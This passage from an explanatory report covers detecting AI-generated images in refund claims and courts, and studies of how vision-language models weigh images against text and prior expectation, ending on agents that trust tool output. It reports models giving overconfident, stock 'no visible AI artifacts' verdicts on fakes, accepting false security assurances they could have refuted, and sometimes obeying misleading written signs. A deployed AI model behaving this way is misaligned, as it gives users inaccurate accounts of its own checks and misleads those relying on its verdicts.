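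These participants also had an advantage over a claims handler, because they knew some of the images were synthetic. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tordjman and others in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, only 41% recognised the images made by ChatGPT as AI-generated. Once they knew some were synthetic, they told those images from real X-rays with an average accuracy of 75%.

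### Models that almost never object

The four models made 800 judgements of real photographs and got every one right. They caught between 32% and 58% of the fakes overall, and between 1% and 14% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. This pattern suggests that the models call an image synthetic only when the signs are overwhelming.

Tan and colleagues separated the models' underlying ability from the threshold by combining each verdict and its confidence rating into a score for how synthetic the image looked. When a fake was compared with a real photograph, Gemini 3 Flash gave the fake the higher score 81% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 78%, GPT-5.1 75% and Qwen3-VL 61%, compared with 69% for people. Three of the four models could tell real from synthetic better than people could, but much of this ability did not show in their verdicts.

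Lowering the threshold might not help much with the hardest generator, because these scores combine all six generators. The researchers suggest that training may discourage models from calling a real picture fake, and that the training data may contain few images from the newest generators. They did not test either explanation.

The models also reported higher confidence than people did, with averages between 6.4 and 6.8 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for people. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but only 29% when it gave a 7. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

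Part of that contrast comes from the design. Six-sevenths of the images the models judged were fake, compared with half of those each person saw. A model that confidently calls most images real will do badly when most are fake and much better when half are real. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.1's "real" verdicts were right only about 20% of the time in this test, but would be right about 93% of the time if nine images in ten were real. The models' overall accuracy was between 42% and 64%, but on an even mix it would have been between 66% and 79%, ahead of people's 65%. A model's high confidence is therefore little help in judging a particular picture, whatever the mix.

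The models' explanations don't help much either. When GPT-5.1 judged an image to be real, 96% of its explanations used stock wording, such as "no visible AI artifacts", compared with 14% of people's explanations. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models called it real with a confidence of 6 or 7, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural lighting and texture.

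These generators and models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Tan and colleagues expect newer releases to change the exact figures quickly. Wu and colleagues list several newer generators, including GPT Image 2.5. A newer vision-language model may also have a different threshold, so a shop should test the model it uses on recent fakes and real photographs.

### What a "looks real" verdict is worth

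A "looks real" verdict should only slightly raise a claims handler's confidence that a picture is a real photograph and not a fake from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. People accepted 64.2% of real photographs and 51.5% of this generator's fakes, so their "looks real" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.642 ÷ 0.515, or about 1.25. The models accepted every real photograph and an average of 94.1% of the fakes, which gives a ratio of 1.00 ÷ 0.941, or about 1.06. A handler who starts at even odds should be about 55% sure that the picture is real after a person accepts it, and about 52% sure after a model does.

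A model's objection to a photograph is much stronger evidence than its acceptance. A model that raised no false alarms on 200 real photographs probably has a true false-alarm rate below 1.5%. It would then be at least four times as likely to object to one of these fakes as to a real photograph. For a person, that ratio is only about 1.35, because people object to so many real photographs.

If a shop uses both a person and a model to check photographs, and either can object, a fake gets through only when both accept it. Assuming their errors are independent, that happens 0.515 × 0.941 = 48.5% of the time, so the shop catches about 52% of the fakes. If the person defers to the model, the shop catches about 6%.

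The errors of people and the models are not fully independent. Across all the images, the correlation between people's correctness and each model's was between 0.26 and 0.34. A pair in which either can object catches at least as many fakes as the person alone, so the pair's true detection rate is between 48.5% and 52%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 claims, 100 of which include fakes from this generator.

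| Rule | Fakes caught (of 100) | Real photographs rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | about 49 | about 322 |
| The person defers to the model | about 6 | 0 |
| Either may object | 49 to 52 | about 322 |
| Both must object | 3 to 6 | 0 |

None of these rules is good enough. Letting either the person or the model object catches about half the fakes, but only about one objection in seven is correct, and the rest are against honest customers. Deferring to the model spares honest customers but lets 94 fakes through. The person who defers may also feel safer than before, because the model has classified the picture as real with high confidence.

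Using several models together helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same images. All four missed 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. Programs built to detect AI images did even worse: the best of the three tested caught 9.2% of the fakes, though all three use methods published between 2020 and 2023. To do better, a shop needs evidence other than the photo itself.

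### A deepfake witness in California

Courts usually have such evidence because they can question witnesses and demand files. This evidence helped a judge reject a deepfake in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the claimants, who had no lawyer, asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial and, with that request, submitted two fake videos that appeared to show a witness testifying.

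Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in the video spoke in a monotone, did not pause in the normal places and used odd words. EDRM quotes the judge's order, which also mentions a looping video feed and a lack of facial expression. Another exhibit seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation, so the judge could compare the two. According to JD Supra's *Objection SustAIned*, the claimants had made the fake from an authentic video of the witness.

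The judge's suspicion grew at a hearing in June 2025, when one claimant said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. The judge pointed out that Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she dismissed the case in September and refused to reconsider in early November.

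The judge added that her reasoning assumed the metadata was accurate, a sensible caveat because people can change metadata. A forger would want the metadata to fit the story, so a match proves little, but a mismatch like this one is harder to explain. The stiff face and voice were flaws in this particular fake, and a better generator would have removed them. An unreachable witness would be just as suspicious even if the video were perfect.

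Few such cases had come to light by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), but known cases exclude the fakes that succeeded. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the court's docket, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice at another hearing. Federal rule-makers learned of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment without any court ruling on whether it is genuine.

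### The low bar for admitting a picture

An American court can let a jury see a picture without being convinced that it is genuine. The party offering the picture needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defence argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake. Prosecutors replied that someone who knew the defendant's voice could identify it. According to Mitchell, the court responded, "That's probably enough to get it in."

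In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the decision to admit a video that showed someone sexually abusing a woman while she slept (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The woman had received the video, and police never found the device that recorded it. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court found her detailed testimony sufficient to admit the video. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

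Courts can therefore admit evidence of very different strength under the same low standard. Voice-cloning software can reproduce a familiar voice, so recognising the voice does little to rule out a fake. In the Iowa case, a forger would have needed to know what the woman's room, clothes and body looked like, as well as the defendant's tattoo, so her testimony was much stronger evidence than a general impression that the video looked real.

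Once the court admits a picture, jurors decide whether it is genuine, and they are probably no better at this than other people. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall and no better than chance on images. Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the type of media they judged least accurately, whereas Tan and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they were more confident. The two studies used different materials, so a court can't rely on confidence as a sign of accuracy.

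### Two draft rules for federal courts

American rule-makers are considering one rule for machine output that a party openly relies on and another for recordings that may be deepfakes. Both respond to possible overtrust, whether in the machine or in the recording.

Proposed Rule 707 covers machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. If the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the standards for experts, which include sufficient data and reliable methods. The text quoted in Law360 exempts "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. Under the rule, a party could not avoid questions about the program's reliability by offering the report without an expert.

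The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, but decided a year later not to advance it. The American Bar Association considers it redundant because the rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would not cover the warrants that led to the wrongful arrests, because it would apply only to evidence in court.

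The deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), is at an earlier stage. Under draft notes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024), a party who objects to a recording must first give the court enough reason to suspect that someone used AI to fabricate or alter it. If the objector succeeds, the other side must show that the recording is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than the present one. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had a draft ready but had not approved it. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

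The Iowa defendant would probably have failed at the first step, because he had no evidence about the video itself. The draft would help more in a case like *Mendones*, where the opposing side could point to the missing witnesses, but it would do nothing about a fake that nobody challenges. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier also want the objector to give a specific reason, but they think courts should then routinely consider technical screening, the file's history and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive.

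### What provenance records show

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing how the file was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the picture itself, and a matching detector checks for it. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI uses both for ChatGPT's images. In July 2026, Google's watermark detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital.

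A generator's watermark is strong evidence that a picture is synthetic, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the picture is real. Suppose half of all fakes carry a detectable watermark and no real photographs do. A real photograph is then twice as likely as a fake to have no detectable watermark. If only one fake in ten carries a watermark, this likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, close to that of a cautious model's "looks real" verdict.

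Many fakes will carry no signal, because anyone can run an open-weight generator on their own computer, outside the controls of a hosted service, and researchers have shown that some watermarks can be removed. An honest customer's photograph can also lose its record when a platform compresses it, software converts the file or someone takes a screenshot, so a shop that treats a missing record as a sign of fraud will reject many honest claims.

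A camera can also digitally sign a photograph when it takes it, which would make outright fabrication much harder. But the signature doesn't show whether the scene was staged. A signed photograph of the Yorkshire fairies would have proved only that a camera had recorded the cardboard figures. In refund fraud, merchants told Zhang and colleagues about customers who tore clothes or broke mirrors themselves, and even a perfect record of how the photograph was made wouldn't show who had caused the damage.

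An AI label doesn't establish whether a claim is true, either. In China, police detained a person who had posted false news of a bridge collapse in Chongqing with a fabricated video, even though the video was correctly labeled as AI-generated.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest linking the picture to the parcel by putting a random pattern or a unique code on the packaging and requiring it to appear in the customer's photograph. A forger who had never seen the marker would struggle to reproduce it, and a customer could not use one picture to claim from four shops. A dishonest customer who had received the parcel could still photograph the marker and add the damage to the picture afterwards.

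Stricter demands for a file's history also favour people who can afford to keep that history. One merchant said that winning an appeal required, among other things, surveillance of every shipment. The woman in the Iowa case had no access to the device that recorded her, so a court that insisted on the video's digital history would have excluded it.

### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

People who distrust every picture also make errors, such as rejecting a real receipt because it is creased. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that participants were too willing to accept synthetic images and audio, but also too quick to dismiss genuine videos and text as fabricated. Urging people to be more suspicious would therefore make some of these errors worse.

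Lawyers use the terms "deepfake defence" and "liar's dividend" for the tactic of dismissing a genuine but damaging recording as fake. The tactic becomes more useful as people learn how convincing fakes can be. Canadian lawyers expect to see more of these accusations as well as more fakes, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026).

In published guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without dismissing it without consideration or accepting it merely because the technology exists (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

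This approach makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. A person framed with a fake video will almost certainly say that it is fake. If guilty people seldom said the same, the denial would be good evidence, but a bare denial takes no effort, so guilty people can make it just as often. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, as it is for a refund claim photograph that is easy to fake.

A court can learn more by asking for evidence that an honest objector is more likely to have than a dishonest one, such as proof of having been elsewhere, a witness to the real conversation, or the original footage the forger worked from, which existed in *Mendones*. Some honest objectors will have none of these, particularly if the forger invented the whole scene, so failing to produce any should count only a little against an objector.

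## How AI models weigh an image against text and expectation

A vision-language model reviewing a refund claim for a broken plate usually has the customer's message as well as a photograph, and perhaps a product description. It also has expectations from training about how plates break. When these conflict, its answer depends on how much weight it gives each one, so it can interpret the photograph correctly and still give the wrong answer if it gives more weight to the text or its expectations.

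### Blind faith in text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Most questions came with a description of the picture that supported either the right answer or a wrong one, and the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. For questions where a model's answer from the picture alone differed from its answer from the text alone, the researchers counted how often it gave each answer when it had both.

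When everyday photographs came with wrong descriptions, Claude Haiku followed the text 83% of the time and the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model 86%. The LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 79% without a description to 29% with a wrong one. Deng and colleagues call this tendency "blind faith in text", but it was much weaker in some models. GPT-4o followed the wrong text 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 10%, and Sonnet's accuracy did not fall.

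Telling a model to focus on the image barely helped. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 14.2% of the time with that instruction and 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text. Extra training on 1,000 examples helped far more, raising the small LLaVA model's accuracy from 29% to 71% when the description was wrong. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when the description was correct.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, because developers build most of these models on language models that have learned from far more text than pictures. They give a mathematical argument that this imbalance leads to larger errors on tasks with pictures, but they did not test the explanation by training models on different mixtures of text and pictures.

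### The same words as text and as a picture

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (September 2026) reported nearly the opposite. They chose factual questions that a model answered the same way from memory five times out of five. They then gave it a passage that contradicted this answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it came as an image. Most of the differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image version 2.5 times as often as the text version on one dataset and 1.6 times as often on the other.

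In Deng's study, models received a picture and a text that disagreed. In Lee's main test, the model received only one of the two, and it competed with the model prior, the answer the model would give from its training alone. A model might give up its own answer more readily for an image than for a text and still side with the text when it has both.

When Lee and colleagues gave models both an image and a text, each supporting a different false answer, the results depended heavily on the order of the two. On one dataset, eight of the 13 models changed which one they favoured when the order changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite effect in Phi-3.5, where text had more influence when it came first.

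The pictures also differed in whether they stated the answer in words, as an image of a passage does, or left the model to work it out from a photograph or a chart. An image of text helps only if the model can read it. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, in views 336 pixels wide, its slight preference for images became a preference for text about as strong as LLaVA's. The small print may have become illegible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

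The results also depend on which models were tested. LLaVA models tended to favour text in both studies, while the model that most clearly favoured images was a commercial one newer than any in Deng's study.

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Tri-PvP* that models also favour images that contain no words. They gave five models a picture, a sound clip and a sentence that each pointed to a different answer, such as three different animals. The picture was either a photograph or a written claim shown as an image, and the sound was either a recording or a spoken claim. The picture's answer was the most common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and evidence type. Most models followed photographs more often than written claims shown as images. When the sound was a spoken claim, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the picture's answer 50% of the time if the picture was a photograph and 13% if it was a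 written claim.

However, each of Piao's photographs showed a single subject, and a person had checked that it was unmistakable, while many of Deng's questions required reading a table or solving a math problem. The strength of the evidence in a picture may therefore matter more than whether the picture is a photograph.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated how strong the evidence from the text and the image was from how much weight the model gave each. They measured four open models' preferences between two answers with only the text, with only the image and with neither, then used these to predict the models' preferences with both. The predictions accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in those preferences. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident predicted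 them clearly less well, so the models were blending the two sources.

With clear images and intact text, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, mainly because it stated the answer outright. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave image evidence more weight per unit than text evidence but could still follow the text. On pictures of real-world scenes, for example, the text gave Qwen3.5-4B 2.9 times as much evidence as the image. The model gave each unit of text evidence about two-thirds as much weight, so the text had 1.9 times as much influence overall. A model that usually follows the text may therefore be responding to stronger evidence rather than overtrusting text.

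### The ideal-observer test

Psychologists judge whether such weights are sensible by comparing people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who uses all the available evidence correctly. In perception experiments, people combine sight and touch almost as well as this observer. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, November 2026) compared four open vision-language models with the same standard.

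The standard is the usual rule for updating odds, written in logarithms. Multiplying by likelihood ratios then becomes addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Here the log-odds compare the rival answer claimed by a document with the answer the image supports:

log-odds = ln [P(rival answer) ÷ P(image's answer)]

Positive values favour the rival. Basavaraj and Chandel measured this number for each question with the image alone, the document alone, both and neither. They subtracted the "neither" value from the other three, which removes the model prior and leaves the shift that the evidence caused. They then fitted this equation:

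combined shift = w_I × image shift + w_T × text shift

The equation has no constant term, because a model with no evidence should not shift. An ideal observer gives the image (w_I) and the text (w_T) a weight of 1 each. A ratio w_T ÷ w_I above 1 means the model gives the text more weight than its own reading of the image, and a ratio below 1 means it gives the text less.

The test used 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs, with each image either sharp or blurred at one of two levels. The document always made a plausible false claim, such as naming a similar animal. Each question appeared with its two answer options in both orders. Measurement noise makes weights look smaller than they are, so the researchers used the differences between the two orders to correct for it. The correction recovered the right weights in simulated models with known weights.

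Suppose a model starts with no preference between two answers, the image shifts the log-odds by 2.0 towards one, and the text shifts them by 1.5 towards the other. An ideal observer ends at −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is odds of about 0.61 to 1, or a 38% probability, for the text's answer. LLaVA-1.6, which leans towards text, weights the image by 0.63 and the text by 0.78. It ends at −2.0 × 0.63 + 1.5 × 0.78 = −0.09 and gives the text's answer 48%. InternVL3, which leans towards the image, uses weights of 0.90 and 0.61. It ends at −2.0 × 0.90 + 1.5 × 0.61, or about −0.89, and gives the text's answer 29%.

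| | Image weight | Text weight | Text ÷ image | Probability of the rival in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 39% |
| InternVL3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 29% |

The weights also show how strong a document's evidence must be to outweigh an image's. An ideal observer follows the document only when its evidence is stronger than the image's. LLaVA-1.6 follows the document when its evidence is about 81% as strong as the image's, while InternVL3 needs it to be about 1.5 times as strong.

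Qwen2-VL looks nearly ideal in the example only because its two weights are similar. Both are well below 1, so it responds too weakly to both sources. If the text's shift were 4.0 instead of 1.5, an ideal observer would give the rival 88%, while Qwen2-VL would give it 79%.

An "ideal" model in this sense could still overtrust its sources. The test measures only whether the model combines two sources consistently, given how it reacts to each one alone. A model that believed every document completely would pass if it gave that misplaced confidence full weight when combining the sources. Calibrated trust also requires knowing how often such documents are false, and in this test the document was false whenever the sources conflicted.

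Adding the evidence also assumes that the two sources are independent. This is doubtful when a photograph and a message come from the same customer, since a dishonest customer would make them agree. It is then sensible to give the second source a weight below 1.

The four models are small and not recent, and three ran in compressed form. Basavaraj and Chandel also tried a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 97% with a correct document to 60% with a false one, and it gave the document's false answer 34% of the time. The researchers could not calculate its weights because Google's interface does not provide the probabilities behind its answers.

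The study also tested a simple safeguard: asking each question again without the documents and using the image-only answer if the two answers differed. When the document was false, this raised the four open models' accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points. When the document was correct but the image was heavily blurred, it lowered their accuracy by 47 to 53 points. Disagreement between the two answers is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is right.

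### Flip pairs

If a photograph shows a horse, a document says "cow" and a model answers "cow", the model may be relying on the document, or it may just tend to answer "cow". To distinguish these, Basavaraj and Chandel matched each such question with a flipped one, in which the photograph shows a cow and the document says "horse". A model that relies on text will answer "cow" and then "horse", and one that relies on images will answer "horse" and then "cow". A model that answers "cow" both times favors that concept, regardless of which source presents it.

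| Share of 816 flip pairs | Followed the text both times | Followed the image both times | Gave the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| InternVL3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |

The ranking agrees with the weights, but 28% to 41% of pairs show no consistent trust in either source. Basavaraj and Chandel overstate the problem when they write that a test in only one direction would have counted all of these pairs as text-following. A model that always answers "cow" follows the text in one question of the pair and the image in the other. For LLaVA-1.6, such pairs account for about a third of all answers that matched the text.

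Some of these pairs may not reflect a preference for a concept either. The two questions use different photographs, so a model could answer "cow" both times because the cow is easy to see in one and the horse is half hidden in the other. A stricter test would also use photographs that the model recognises equally easily without a document.

### When expectation overrides the image

A model's expectations show up in flip pairs as a nuisance, because the pairs are meant to test something else. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied these expectations directly, using images that contradict them. In one image, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. The model completes a statement about the picture, which shows whether it answers "eagle" or "parrot". They tested eleven open models of eight different designs, and used only pictures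 for which the model gave the expected answer when it had no image.

With clear images, the open models gave the image's answer 64% to 82% of the time, so their expectations won in the remaining 18% to 36% of cases. Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the images or added noise, and described the results with an equation much like the ideal observer's:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × strength of prior + constant

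The strength of the prior here is how much the model favours the expected answer without an image. All eleven models gave the answer shown in the image more often when the image was clearer, and ten did so less often when the prior was stronger. The eleventh, Gemma-3, also did so less often with a stronger prior, but that result could have been due to chance. The two effects generally added together, with neither changing the size of the other. In tests that blurred the image at the size the model receives, the strongest blur reduced how often the answer matched the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

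The size at which researchers blur a picture matters because some models shrink every picture before processing it, and shrinking removes most of a mild blur. Blurring the full-size picture seemed to have almost no effect on three models, but blurring it after shrinking had a clear effect.

If a picture is too blurred to identify the bird, it is sensible to rely on expectation and guess "parrot". Expectation is a problem when it overrides a picture that clearly shows the eagle. People often look at an image to find the unusual detail, and a model that describes what scans normally look like will miss what is different about an abnormal scan.

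### The object that contradicts the prior

The outcome depends mostly on the object that contradicts the expected answer, rather than on the picture as a whole. Blurring only that object reduced the odds of the answer shown in the image, relative to the expected one, by a factor of 1.8 to 6.8. Turning the object grey also had an effect, but turning an equally large area elsewhere grey made almost no difference. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring only the object increased how often models chose the answer shown in the image by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested.

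Sharpening the object in an already clear picture, or raising its contrast, did not help any of the nine models, although the researchers had also predicted that it would. Cropping the picture to the object lowered the success rate in eight of them. The models had apparently already picked up what the object showed, so making it clearer added nothing.

Vankadaru and DuTell also ran parts of the experiment on three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three gave the image's answer more often when the image was clearer. They gave it 83% to 91% of the time when given only a crop of the object, and 30% to 51% of the time when given a random crop of the same size.

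Clarity and prior strength are poor predictors of individual answers. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes on new pictures. Given one picture that overrode the prior and one that didn't, the equation would correctly identify which was which 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Barua's much better predictions came from measuring how strongly each image influenced the model. Vankadaru and DuTell used the blur setting as their measure of clarity, but the same setting can hide a small eagle and leave a large one recognisable. The 3% to 10% figure may therefore be due more to this crude measure than to how models decide.

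The finding about the object did not hold when the researchers asked three LLaVA models yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs. Editing the relevant object mattered no more than editing the rest of the picture. The models' expectations there were mostly a general tendency to answer yes or to answer no, with little connection to any object. Of the 19 tests the researchers specified in advance, two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven had mixed results and three could not be completed.

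### Where in the network the image loses

A vision-language model processes its input through a stack of layers before producing an answer. To find where the picture's evidence reaches the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell ran a model on a colour picture and replaced some of its internal signals with those from a grey version, one group of layers at a time. They replaced signals either at the positions that hold the picture or at the position that produces the answer.

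In the early layers, replacing the activations at the picture's positions had as much effect as turning the picture grey. In the late layers, only replacing those at the answer's position had much effect. The shift happened 53% to 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. It happened at about the same point when the picture agreed with the model's expectations, so the models do not seem to have a separate mechanism for handling conflicts.

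Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, found something similar when false text, rather than an expectation, contradicted the image. They converted the signals at each layer into a provisional answer. When LLaVA-1.6 followed the false text, its middle layers had often favoured the correct answer from the image. The later layers shifted towards the text in 85% of these failures, and towards the image in 89% of the cases where the model did not follow the text. The provisional answers are approximate because developers train the conversion step for the last layer. Still, both studies suggest that models often register what a picture shows and then give a different answer.

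Correcting this inside the network has had limited success, and strengthening an image's influence is much harder than weakening it. Li and colleagues restored the middle layers' answer when it had high confidence but was suppressed later in the network, which raised accuracy on conflict tests by up to 9.4 percentage points. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the 20 components that contributed most to the image's answer. This corrected 12% to 33% of the cases where models had answered from expectation instead of the image, but on a second dataset it also caused too many errors on images that models had previously answered from correctly.

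### Ignored images, false images and written commands

In all these conflicts, a model can fail by ignoring an image. The opposite failure is trusting a false one. The two are easy to confuse because the same picture can be used to answer different questions. A model asked what a picture of an eagle shows is wrong to answer "parrot", even if the picture is AI-generated. But a picture of a broken vase is only evidence that a customer's vase is broken, so a model can describe a fake photograph perfectly and still be wrong to approve the refund. The models in Tan's experiment accepted most synthetic photographs from the best generators.

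Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, found that images made models more willing to reshare political news. Claude 3 Haiku was the most robust of the four models they tested. This resembles the experiments in which pictures raised people's belief in claims, although resharing is a form of reliance and does not show whether a model would call the claim true. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that sequences of genuine pictures led commercial models to accept false claims 62% of the time on average and open-weight models 69%.

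Treating words in an image as a command is a mistake about authority rather than evidence, since a model may read a sign perfectly and still have no reason to obey it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that AI agents handled such signs unreliably, either ignoring useful ones or following misleading ones.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Giving images more weight would help a model notice the eagle, but it would also give a forged receipt more influence. Lee and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer factual answers over those in misleading images. The training barely changed the model's strong preference for the image when the image came last, and it made the model's preference for the text even stronger when the text came last. Training it instead on examples of conflicting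 evidence reduced both preferences, one only slightly, and the model still used reliable images.

A model can also report the disagreement and leave it unresolved, which would let a claims handler decide what to check. Few models do this without being asked. In Piao's experiment, models were most likely to point out the conflict or list all three answers when every source was a written or spoken claim. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60% of those cases, and the other four models did so in 1.5% to 13.6%.

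## AI agents that rely on tools and on unproven claims

An AI agent that handles refund claims often has sources besides the photograph and the customer's message. It can search the web, run a calculation or ask another model to read a document. Like the pilot or the radiologist, the agent then decides whether to check evidence that something else supplied. Several 2026 studies tested how models respond to false evidence, which was nearly always text.

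### False notes about computer code

*Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tested models that look for security flaws in software. The researchers used 916 pairs of functions, which are short blocks of C or C++ code. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and the fixed version of that function. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, produced notes on each function, such as that the code checks a value before using it or that no such check exists.

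The researchers then replaced some of the true notes with false ones about the same operations. Some were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing, and others were false alarms that a fixed function lacked a check it had. The model could refute either kind by reading the function. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions that one DeepSeek model caught from 75% to 64%, and the share fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. The DeepSeek model correctly judged 79% of fixed functions not vulnerable when given false alarms, compared with 67% when given true notes, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check.

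Accuracy is a poor measure of deference, because a model that flags nearly every function will catch the vulnerable ones whatever the notes claim. The researchers therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true note)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true note)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

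A model that followed false assurances and false alarms equally would have an asymmetry of zero. The researchers predicted a positive value before running seven new models. The average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them slightly away from "vulnerable".

The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of false alarms in its answers, but only about 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that it could usually identify a false assurance, but often didn't verify the claim when answering. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since it is easier to find a check that exists than to establish that none does. Another model, Qwen-plus, disputed assurances more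 often than alarms.

### An inexact match with omission and commission errors

When a model accepts a tool's false assurance and misses a real problem, the result resembles an omission error, but the cause is closer to that of a commission error. The students in the flight simulator made omission errors when their aid gave no alert, whereas the model accepts a false statement. The models' responses to false alarms fit the human pattern even less well. Skitka's students mostly followed their aid's false recommendations, but most models checked the alarms and often rejected them. The English screening readers are a better match, because they dismissed many false marks but missed cancers that the software had left unmarked.

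One condition in the code study resembled silence, because the notes were true but covered only operations unrelated to the vulnerability. These notes changed accuracy by one point or less in the two configurations tested, which gives no sign of omission errors in the strict sense. But accuracy was calculated over vulnerable and fixed functions together, so fewer false alarms could have offset more missed vulnerabilities.

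### Wrong answers from search engines and calculators

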